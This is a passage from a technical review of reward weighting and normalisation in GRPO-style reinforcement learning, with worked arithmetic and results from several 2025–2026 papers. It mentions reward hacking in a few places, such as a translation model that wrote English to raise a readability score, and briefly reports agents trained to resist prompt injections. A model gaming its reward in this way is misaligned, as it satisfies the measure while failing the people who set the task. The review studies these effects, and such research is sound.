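Correlation between the rewards can even make an effective weight negative. In the same group, with equal nominal weights, the rule reward of the one passing response is 0.875 above the group mean. If its learned score is more than 0.875 points (less than half a standard deviation) below the mean, its advantage is negative and the update makes that response less likely. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its learned score would have to be 7.9 points below the mean, but in a group of eight with a standard deviation of 2, no score can be more than 5.3 points from the mean.

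### When every response passes or fails

In a saturated group, the rule's deviations are all zero, so only the learned reward $\ell$ remains, with weight $w_\ell$:

$$A_i = \frac{w_\ell\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)}{w_\ell\,\mathrm{std}(\ell)} = \frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

The weight cancels. A learned reward with a weight of 0.001 produces the same advantages as one with a weight of 0.5, and they are as large overall as in any other group. The learned reward therefore sets the size of the update as well as its direction. (The tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator matters only if the weighted scores are almost identical.)

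Lowering the learned reward's weight to limit reward hacking therefore weakens it only in groups that contain both passes and fails. If each response passes with probability 1/8, about 34% of groups of eight are saturated. Suppose the rule has weight 0.9 and the learned reward has weight 0.1, and the learned scores have a standard deviation of 2 in every group and no correlation with the rule. Averaged over all groups, the rule then accounts for about 48% of the variance in advantages, far less than its nominal 90%.

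Normalisation also cancels the spread of the learned scores, so eight scores between 7.01 and 7.03 can produce the same advantages as eight scores between 2 and 9. When the learned scores are tied, normalisation rescales the rule's reward in the same way, and the rule produces a full-sized update whatever its weight.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Some developers subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO and the DeepSeek-V3.2 model as examples. Developers originally left out the division to avoid favouring questions of a particular difficulty. With a single pass/fail reward, dividing makes a group with one pass in eight count as much overall as a group with four passes in eight, although rewards vary less in the first group.

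Without the division, the advantage is $\sum_k w_k(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)$. Omitting it changes how much each group counts, but not the effective weights within a group, because the divisor was common to all the rewards. In a saturated group, the advantages are now proportional to the learned reward's weight. If that weight is 0.1 and the learned reward has a standard deviation of 2, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.36 in a group with one pass. Reducing the weight to 0.01 makes the saturated group's advantages a tenth as large.

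In the example with a pass probability of 1/8, this raises the rule's share of the variance over all groups from 48% to 66%. Developers must still choose weights that allow for the learned reward's larger scale.

### Advantage collapse

Liu and colleagues identify a different problem with normalising a sum. They consider two responses and two binary rewards with equal weights, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (The values are not −1 and 1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.) This is *advantage collapse* in the multi-reward sense. Liu and colleagues argue that when the other response earns neither reward, a response that earns both should get a larger advantage than a response that earns only one.

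Omitting the standard deviation gives these cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But Liu and colleagues found that, for larger groups or more rewards, this change only slightly increased the number of distinct sets of advantages, while normalising each reward separately increased it much more. The count is an imperfect measure of the training signal, because adding random noise to the rewards would also increase the count.

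Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to graded rewards in *BalCapRL*, a method for training models to caption images. If the other responses in a group are held fixed, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on the total of its rewards. A caption with high accuracy and low coverage therefore gets the same advantage as one with low accuracy and high coverage if their totals match.

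The proposition is correct, but it is a weaker objection to GRPO than it seems. A developer who sums rewards chooses to treat captions with equal totals as equally good. If two such captions are not equally good, either the weights are wrong or the rewards should not be summed. Exact ties are also rare with graded scores. The stronger objection is that the developer's weights may not produce the intended balance when the rewards have different spreads.

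### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, standardises each reward within the group before it applies the weights:

$$H_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

It then subtracts the mean of $H$ over the whole batch of prompts and divides by the standard deviation. This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training occasionally failed to converge.

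In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 1 now give −0.71 and 0.71 before the batch step, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. But some ties remain. If two of three responses earn only one of the rewards and the third earns only the other, all three have a total of 1. The separate terms for the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every response gets an advantage of zero, just as under GRPO. Liu and colleagues cite this case and state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but only the separate terms are non-zero.

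Within one group, GDPO is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights are $w_k/\mathrm{std}(r_k)$, recalculated for every group. For uncorrelated rewards, the effective weight becomes $w_k^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, which doesn't depend on the rewards' spreads. Two varying rewards with equal nominal weights have effective weights of 50% each, even if they are correlated, unless they cancel completely. Nominal weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the rule-based reward an effective weight of 98.8%, compared with 69% under GRPO when one response in eight passed. A developer who switches to GDPO and keeps the old weights may therefore greatly change the balance between the rewards.

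GDPO also stops the weight from cancelling in saturated groups, because its final divisor is computed over the whole batch. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and uncorrelated rewards, advantages in a saturated group are about a ninth as large as those in a group where both rewards vary.

### GDPO's tests

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, maths and code, using only rule-based rewards. The tests show how the normalisation handles several such rewards, but not how it handles the unbounded scores of a reward model.

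The tool-calling experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, trained on 4,000 examples with four responses per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the required structure. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool calls matched reference answers. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

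| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Over the five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached higher values on both rewards during training, although the time it took to learn the format varied more between runs. The table's averages have no measure of spread, so the larger model's 0.6-point gap in format could be due to chance.

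The GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation learned the content of tool calls but not the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the wider range of the correctness reward probably also contributed. When all responses in a group receive the same correctness reward, ordinary GRPO scales a difference in format reward up to a full-sized update. Without the division, that update stays small, and most of the batch's update comes from groups in which correctness varies.

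For maths, Liu and colleagues used two rewards, each either 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the share of overlong responses in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
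| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO shortened responses more than GRPO did and lost less accuracy, but neither method improved on the starting accuracy. Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four.

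In the training curves for the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, which lowered correctness early in training. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall and its longest responses got longer. Liu and colleagues report five runs only for tool calling, so this late decline is less certain to recur. They also found that changing the nominal weights did not reliably shift the balance between length and correctness.

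For code, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that counted only if every test passed. GDPO raised the average share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks, with about the same number of overlong responses. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, test results were almost identical under the two methods, but GDPO lowered the share of overlong responses by 2.7 to 4.1 points and the share of programs with errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

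### The same idea in MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues proposed the same separate standardisation the year before, without the step over the whole batch. They wanted to address the imbalance between rewards with different variances. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each of $K$ rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its variance. They also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

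The simplest experiment in the MO-GRPO paper is a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among 50 actions. Three rewards measure the value of each action, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also has a tenth of the noisiest one subtracted from it, so the two partly conflict. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO did, with or without dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO. Both versions of GRPO learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all. The set-up favours equalising the rewards' influence, because the reward with the largest variance is also the least reliable.

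In the translation experiments, one reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other scored how easy the text was to read. With GRPO, a Llama model's Japanese readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66.

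The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, picked the trained model's translations over the starting model's. Sarashina is a Japanese language model. The trained models all have about three billion parameters.

| Language and model | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
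| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO won in every case, but the rewards do not fully explain the wins. Qwen's Japanese translations beat those of the starting model 88.8% of the time, although their BLEURT score stayed at 0.67 and their readability score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

Correcting the reward worked nearly as well as changing the normalisation. After training for Chinese with GRPO, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO achieved with the same penalty.

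Their instruction-following test comes closest to mixing a reward model with a rule. It combined the score of a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a graded rule for staying near a reference length.

| Model and method | Reward-model score | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, GRPO without standard deviation | 6.24 | 0.34 |
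| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama, before training | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Llama, GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama, GRPO without standard deviation | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO raised the reward-model score while the length reward fell, as expected if the reward-model score varied more. MO-GRPO barely changed either reward. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict. It may also mean that the two standardised rewards largely cancelled and the model learned little. A developer who wanted better answers and would accept some extra length would have gained little from the training.

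### Captions with and without separate normalisation

Ye and colleagues report a larger effect in image captioning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three rewards, for which language-model judges scored the accuracy of a caption's statements, its coverage of a reference caption, and its writing quality. All three rewards have equal weights in the comparison below. DCScore measures accuracy and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption supports answering questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

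| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed rewards, GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separately normalised rewards | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Training on the normalised sum made the model worse than it was before training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to GRPO losing fine distinctions between combinations of rewards. The shorter captions suggest that the accuracy reward may instead have dominated the sum because it varied most. This would favour captions that assert less, since they have fewer chances to be wrong. Running GRPO with weights adjusted for each reward's spread would help separate the two explanations.

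### Changing only the divisor

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum and change what GRPO divides it by. They start from the fact that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, including each part's covariance with itself. When rewards rise and fall together, the variance of the total grows and GRPO's advantages shrink. A reward with a large spread can dominate this adjustment. CorrGRPO therefore replaces each covariance with a correlation $\rho_{lm}$, which does not depend on scale:

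$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with four responses and three rewards. Two of the rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and the third has a variance of 14.17, or 91% of the total of 15.55. In CorrGRPO's divisor, the third reward counts no more than the others.

The third reward still dominates the numerator in Hu and colleagues' example, with an effective weight of 93% under both GRPO and CorrGRPO. As they point out, CorrGRPO multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same positive number, so it cannot change the effective weights within a group. It does change how much each group counts, as omitting the standard deviation does. In a saturated group where only one learned reward varies, the divisor is 1, so the advantages are proportional to that reward's weight.

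The formula can also produce extremely large advantages when every response in a group earns exactly one of two binary rewards and the rewards have different weights. The correlation between the rewards is then −1, so the four terms under the square root add up to zero while the totals still differ, and only the small stabilising constant limits the advantages.

Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven weighted rewards, all computed by running or analysing the code. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

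| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

This is also an independent test of GDPO, which did about as well as GRPO at three model sizes and 1.6 points better at the largest. CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size, but adding its divisor to GDPO at 7 billion parameters lowered the average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

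For tool calling, CorrGRPO's share of completely correct calls was higher than GRPO's by 4.2 points for one model and 1.4 points for two others. The test set had 80 examples, so 1.4 points is about one example. On API-Bank, a separate tool-use benchmark, the gains were 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output). They used one binary reward for completing the task and another for resisting the attack. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, the attack success rate was lower after CorrGRPO than after GRPO for all three models: 5.5% versus 8.8%, 6.2% versus 13.5%, and 8.0% versus 13.9%.

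The main experiments do not compare CorrGRPO with GRPO without the standard deviation, so they cannot show whether the gains come from the correlations. CorrGRPO can also change the size of the advantages. For two binary rewards with equal weights and equal spreads, its advantages are at most about half the size of GRPO's. Smaller updates could explain some of the results, including Hu and colleagues' observation that their models' output stayed more varied for longer.

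### Rare passes and trivial differences

Normalising each reward separately makes every reward that varies count, even one that varies for a bad reason. If a fraction $p$ of a group passes, a pass has a standardised value of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is 1 when half the group passes, 2.65 when one in eight does and 3.87 when one in sixteen does. In the equal-weight example with one pass in eight, passing adds 0.43 to the response's advantage under GRPO. Under GDPO it adds about 1.87, if both rewards vary and are uncorrelated in every group of the batch.

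Giving a rare pass a larger push helps if the answer is correct, but rare passes are also the most likely to be mistakes by the rule. If 1% of responses are correct and the rule wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about half of all passes are mistakes. GRPO also amplifies rare passes when the rule is its only reward. If the rule's reward is summed with a learned reward of larger spread before normalisation, the larger spread reduces this amplification. Normalising the two rewards separately restores it.

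GDPO also gives rare failures more weight than GRPO does, which may have helped it in the maths experiments. If 15 of 16 responses meet the length limit and half are correct, the length reward lowers the overlong response's advantage by about 2.7 under GDPO, compared with 1.7 under GRPO. This would fit the finding that the longest responses kept getting shorter under GDPO but grew under GRPO.

Learned rewards have the opposite problem, because small differences between them may be noise. Suppose four of eight responses pass, and the learned scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the two rewards are added without normalisation, the rule-based reward accounts for 99.96% of the variance. If each is first normalised separately and the two are weighted equally, the noise accounts for half. If the noise is normally distributed, it gives about 18% of the passing responses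 a negative advantage.

Equal influence may also be the wrong aim even when the scores are meaningful. For the bakery slogans, separate normalisation with equal weights gives the charming 22-word slogan +0.15 and the short, flat one −0.15, which reverses their order under the plain sum. Doubling the learned scores would no longer affect the ranking, but the normalisation doesn't account for how much the word limit matters. To put the short slogan ahead, the developer has to give the rule at least 1.15 times the learned reward's weight. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that equal weights can be a poor choice when rewards differ in importance or reliability.

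Ichihara and colleagues also tested a remedy that avoids magnifying noise. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once from earlier translation data and kept them fixed, rather than recalculating them for every group. Scores that differ by 0.01 then stay close together unless such differences are typical of that reward. Fixed scales prevented reward hacking and worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, which suggests that most of MO-GRPO's benefit came from putting the rewards on comparable scales. However, the estimates have to suit the data. They found that reward statistics differed between types of text, which made learning with fixed scales unstable.

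## What happens when the weights are changed and everything else is held fixed?

To isolate the effect of a reward weight, researchers would train the same model on the same dataset with different weights, repeating each setting to measure how much runs differ by chance. Several published sweeps change only the weights, but most use a single training run per setting.

### A rule mixed with a reward model

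Tao and colleagues ran the most direct test as a side experiment to HERO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with a weighted sum of two rewards. The rule-based reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference. The learned reward was the score from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths. They gave the rule-based reward a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

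The table also includes their runs on each reward alone, which are the two ends of the weighting scale. The runs that mix the two rewards appear to use the same 2,000 training problems as these single-reward runs.

| Weight on the rule | Four easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify test |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| 0 (reward model only) | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
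| 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| 1 (rule only) | 58.3 | 61.0 |

The last column appears to cover only HardVerify-Math, the 250-problem set on which Tao and colleagues also compared checkers. HERO's score in that column matches its HardVerify-Math score, not its average over the two hard-to-verify tests.

Scores barely change with the weights. On the hard-to-verify test, the three mixtures differ by 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250. If two models' results differ on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points from the choice of questions alone.

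The easy-to-verify scores vary more but show no trend. A weight of 0.9 scored lowest, 2.8 points below a weight of 0.5 and 2.4 points below a weight of 1. The jump between 0.9 and 1 could be real, because at 1 the learned reward no longer drives the saturated groups, but it could also be chance. Tao and colleagues averaged these scores over eight answers per problem, which reduces random variation from sampling answers but not from training.

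A curve may be flat because the two rewards mostly agreed, so that almost any weight reinforced the same responses. It therefore doesn't prove that the balance is unimportant. Tao and colleagues took the responses from one training step and measured how often, within each group, the reward model scored a response that passed the rule above one that failed. The average over groups was 79% and the median was 92%.

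The effective weights may also have been far from the nominal ones. In the earlier example of a group with four passes out of eight, nominal rule weights of 0.5 and 0.9 gave effective weights of 5.9% and 84%. A nominal weight of 0.1 would give 0.08%, so two of the three mixtures could have been close to training on the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues do not specify how they scaled the scores in these mixtures.

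And both columns measure only correctness. If the learned reward made solutions clearer or better organised, these tests would not register it.

All three mixtures improved on the starting model by at least 7 points and ended within 2.4 points of the run that used only the rule. These results don't show that naive mixing destabilises training, although Tao and colleagues take them as evidence that it does. The scores suggest that adding the reward model's score improved correctness little or not at all at any of the three weights, whereas HERO, which lets the rule set the range of the learned score, reached 62.0 and 73.2.

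### A length limit at four weights

Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the length reward in their maths experiments, which used two rule-based rewards and no learned reward. A correct answer always earned 1, and a response within the 4,000-token limit earned 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B at each weight with both GRPO and GDPO. The table shows accuracy on AIME and average accuracy across five maths benchmarks, with the share of overlong responses in brackets.

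| Weight on length | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Five tests, GRPO | Five tests, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% (85.6%) | 55.4% (85.6%) | 68.0% (54.2%) | 68.0% (54.2%) |
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 67.8% (1.0%) | 68.7% (0.5%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 68.7% (0.9%) | 68.6% (0.5%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) |

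Liu and colleagues conclude that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. Consistent with this, about 95% of answers to AIME problems stayed within the length limit even when the length reward had a weight of 0.25, compared with 14% before training.

The weight may still have had some effect on correctness. With GRPO, AIME accuracy rose each time the weight on length was lowered, by 3.1 points in total. But AIME has only 30 problems, and with GDPO the rise was smaller and uneven.

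There is also a simpler explanation than a preference for easy rewards. Suppose a long attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p_L$ and a short attempt with probability $p_S$. With a weight of $w$ on length, their average rewards are

$$R_{\text{long}} = p_L, \qquad R_{\text{short}} = p_S + w$$

The long attempt earns more only if the extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. At a weight of 0.25, that means more than 25 percentage points.

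On AIME, the extra length seems to be worth much less than that. Accuracy fell by only about 5 points when GRPO with equal weights made nearly all responses short. That puts the break-even weight for an average problem at around 0.05, a fifth of the lowest weight that Liu and colleagues tried. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because training also improved the model's short answers. Short answers may therefore have maximized the weighted sum at all four weights, at least on most problems. If so, training correctly optimized the weighted sum, but all four weights were too high for the developer's purpose.

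Runs at weights of 0.05 or 0.01 would help decide between the two explanations. But GRPO complicates the test, because when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, the length reward alone sets the advantages, however small its weight.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the sweep with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. Changing the length reward's weight then had a more predictable effect. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, the average share of overlong responses rose from 10.7% to 20.2% with GRPO and from 4.9% to 13.8% with GDPO.

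This is because a short attempt now earns $p_S(1+w)$ on average, so a long attempt earns more on average if it is over $1+w$ times as likely to succeed. For a problem that short attempts solve 10% of the time, with a weight of 0.25, long attempts earn more if they succeed more than 12.5% of the time. Under the original reward, they would have to succeed more than 35% of the time.

### An exponent in place of a weight

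Some developers multiply rewards instead of adding them. An ordinary weight then has no effect, because doubling one factor doubles every total and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. The counterpart of a weight is an exponent. With quality $Q$, diversity $D$ and exponent $a$, the reward and its logarithm are

$$r = Q^a D, \qquad \log r = a \log Q + \log D$$

Doubling diversity offsets a 50% fall in quality at $a = 1$, but only a 29% fall at $a = 2$.

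*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used a product of this kind, with an exponent of 1, to train Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended prompts creatively. Quality was a reward model's score, passed through a logistic function. Diversity was a response's average distance from the other responses in its group, calculated from embeddings (numerical representations of the text) that another model produced. Both factors therefore depend on trained models, and neither is a pass/fail rule.

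With the plain product, diversity on a test of 100 prompts rose from 12.3 to 26.0 out of 100, while quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5. When Albalak and colleagues added a third factor to the product, for distance from the original model's responses, diversity rose to 34.0 and quality fell to 77.3.

A higher exponent on the quality factor would penalise poor responses more but would hardly favour an excellent response over an adequate one. The factor was $\sigma(s + 5)$, where $s$ is the reward model's raw score. Squaring it lowers the quality of a response with a raw score of −5 from 0.5 to 0.25, but a response with a raw score of 0 already has a quality of 0.993, which falls only to 0.987.

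With the three-factor reward, quality fell further, to 69.1, when Albalak and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 64.

### Business process diagrams

Changing the weights had much larger effects in Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram of its steps, decisions and participants. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 in three ways:

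- Syntax is the average score on 16 rules of the diagram language, such as having a start event and joining every branch that splits off.
- Readability (the paper's "pragmatic quality") combines 15 measures of complexity, and mostly favours small, simple diagrams.
- Fidelity ("semantic quality") combines seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

None of these rewards is learned. A valid diagram earned the weighted sum of its three scores, and an output that could not be turned into one earned −1. The weights were either equal or 3:1:1, which gives one score 60% of the total weight.

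Rombach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without earlier fine-tuning on example diagrams. They used GSPO, which calculates advantages within a group as GRPO does but applies the probability ratio to a whole response. Each group had four responses. They trained each model from both starting points with each of six reward functions, which gave 24 trained models. They then generated test outputs from each trained model in two ways, for a total of 48 configurations.

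The table shows results for the fine-tuned models on 105 test descriptions, with one output per description. The three scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Model and weighting | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
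| Llama, 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, 60% on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, 60% on syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, 60% on readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, 60% on fidelity | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

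For Llama, every score was lower when it had 60% of the weight than when it had a third. Syntax fell the most, from 0.926 to 0.662. Rombach and colleagues call this policy collapse, because the model's syntax scores clustered tightly around the low value regardless of which process it had to draw.

For Qwen, extra weight on syntax did not significantly change the syntax score. Extra weight on readability raised readability by 0.023 but lowered syntax by 0.079 on the descriptions where both models produced valid diagrams. Readability rose under all three unequal weightings, even when the extra weight was on something else. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability is the easiest score to improve, since a model can always draw a simpler diagram.

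Llama collapsed when trained on the syntax-weighted reward, even though a much better policy for that reward existed. When test outputs are scored with that reward, counting −1 for each invalid output, the model trained on it averages about 0.32, while the model trained with equal weights averages about 0.81.

Rombach and colleagues attribute the failure to the makeup of the groups. They argue that with 60% of the weight on syntax, the ranking of responses depends mainly on one score, and the advantages become noisy if the responses barely differ on it. The formula for the advantage doesn't support this. If all four responses tie on syntax, only readability and fidelity determine the advantages. Their weights are equal to each other under both weightings, so the advantages are identical to those in the equal-weight run.

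For much of Llama's early training, the three weights can hardly have mattered. Only 36 of the fine-tuned model's 105 test outputs were valid. At that rate, if all prompts were equally hard, about 80% of groups of four would contain both valid and invalid outputs. Suppose a group has two invalid outputs that score −1 and two valid ones that score 0.7 and 0.8. The difference between the two valid diagrams then accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in reward, and the rest comes from the gap between valid and invalid outputs.

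Rombach and colleagues also tested a reward of 0 instead of −1 for invalid outputs, with equal weights. Llama's scores did not change significantly. Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750, while its readability score rose to 0.964. Qwen's syntax scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the test descriptions, apparently because the model had converged on one simple template for every process.

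They argue that the penalty had kept Qwen's diagrams varied, since different processes need different valid diagrams, and that Llama did not need the penalty because it rarely produced invalid diagrams. Their counts cast doubt on both explanations. Qwen's template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, so its diagrams could be valid without being varied. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama produced 69 invalid outputs, compared with 27 for Qwen.

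### The same reward, trained twice

Rombach and colleagues wrote two separate implementations of the equal-weight reward and trained each model with both, which provides a check on all these comparisons. The two implementations give the same score to any given diagram. The table shows the syntax scores from the two runs, with the number of valid diagrams in brackets.

| Model and starting point | One implementation | The other |
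|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.869 (101) | 0.926 (102) |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 0.839 (39) | 0.664 (88) |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.876 (101) | 0.888 (101) |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 0.895 (87) | 0.875 (94) |

For Llama without fine-tuning, two runs with mathematically identical rewards had syntax scores 0.175 apart. One run scored 0.664 on syntax, 0.885 on readability and 0.546 on fidelity, almost exactly the same as the syntax-weighted run that collapsed (0.662, 0.884 and 0.551). So Llama can reach the same poor state with equal weights.

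Rombach and colleagues note the resemblance and suggest that a bad starting point and a bad weighting get a run stuck in the same state. But the other implementation started from the same model and did not get stuck. Whether a run gets stuck may depend on chance or on some small difference between the two programs.

The two averages are hard to compare because they cover only valid diagrams, 39 for the run that scored 0.839 and 88 for the run that scored 0.664. A model that succeeds only on easy descriptions can have a high average. Counting each invalid output as 0 lowers the first run's average to 0.31 and the second's to 0.56, which reverses their order.

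The paper's significance tests cannot show whether the weights caused the differences. They treat the test descriptions as the sample, so a small p-value shows that two trained models differ, but not why. The same kind of test gave a p-value below 0.00002 for the two fine-tuned Llama models, even though they were trained on identical rewards. Isolating the effect of the weights would require repeated training runs, and each weighting had only one.

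Llama's two pairs of runs with identical rewards suggest that syntax varies between such runs with a standard deviation of roughly 0.09, which implies about 0.13 for the difference between two runs. The drop of 0.264 with extra weight on syntax is twice the latter figure, while the drops of 0.055 with extra weight on readability and 0.125 with extra weight on fidelity are within it. This estimate rests on only two pairs, and a standard deviation describes the runs poorly if they either collapse or don't.

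The weighting may also have affected the number of valid diagrams. Among runs that started from the fine-tuned Llama, the three with equal weights (including the one without a penalty) produced 99 to 102 valid diagrams, and the three with unequal weights produced 38 to 82. If the weighting made no difference, the unequal runs would take the bottom three places by chance one time in 20. Without fine-tuning, the two sets of runs averaged almost the same number, 68 and 67. The study therefore provides some evidence that a 3:1:1 weighting harmed one fine-tuned model, but this is weak support for the paper's general advice to use equal weights by default, especially since the study tried no milder ratio.

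Variation between runs can also hide an effect. The maths mixtures and the length sweep have no reported repeats, so their flat curves could easily hide a real difference of 2 or 3 points between weights, and the dip at a rule weight of 0.9 could be due to chance. For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained each model five times. Five runs per weighting in the diagram study would cut the standard deviation of a difference in Llama's syntax score from about 0.13 to 0.06, enough to confirm or dismiss the drop of 0.264 but not the drop of 0.055.

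## How does an imbalance between the rewards lead to reward hacking?

When one reward completely dominates the other, the damage can be far larger than the few points that separated the weights in the maths sweeps. Most of the evidence comes from runs with a single reward, at either end of the weighting scale.

### Why a learned reward stops working

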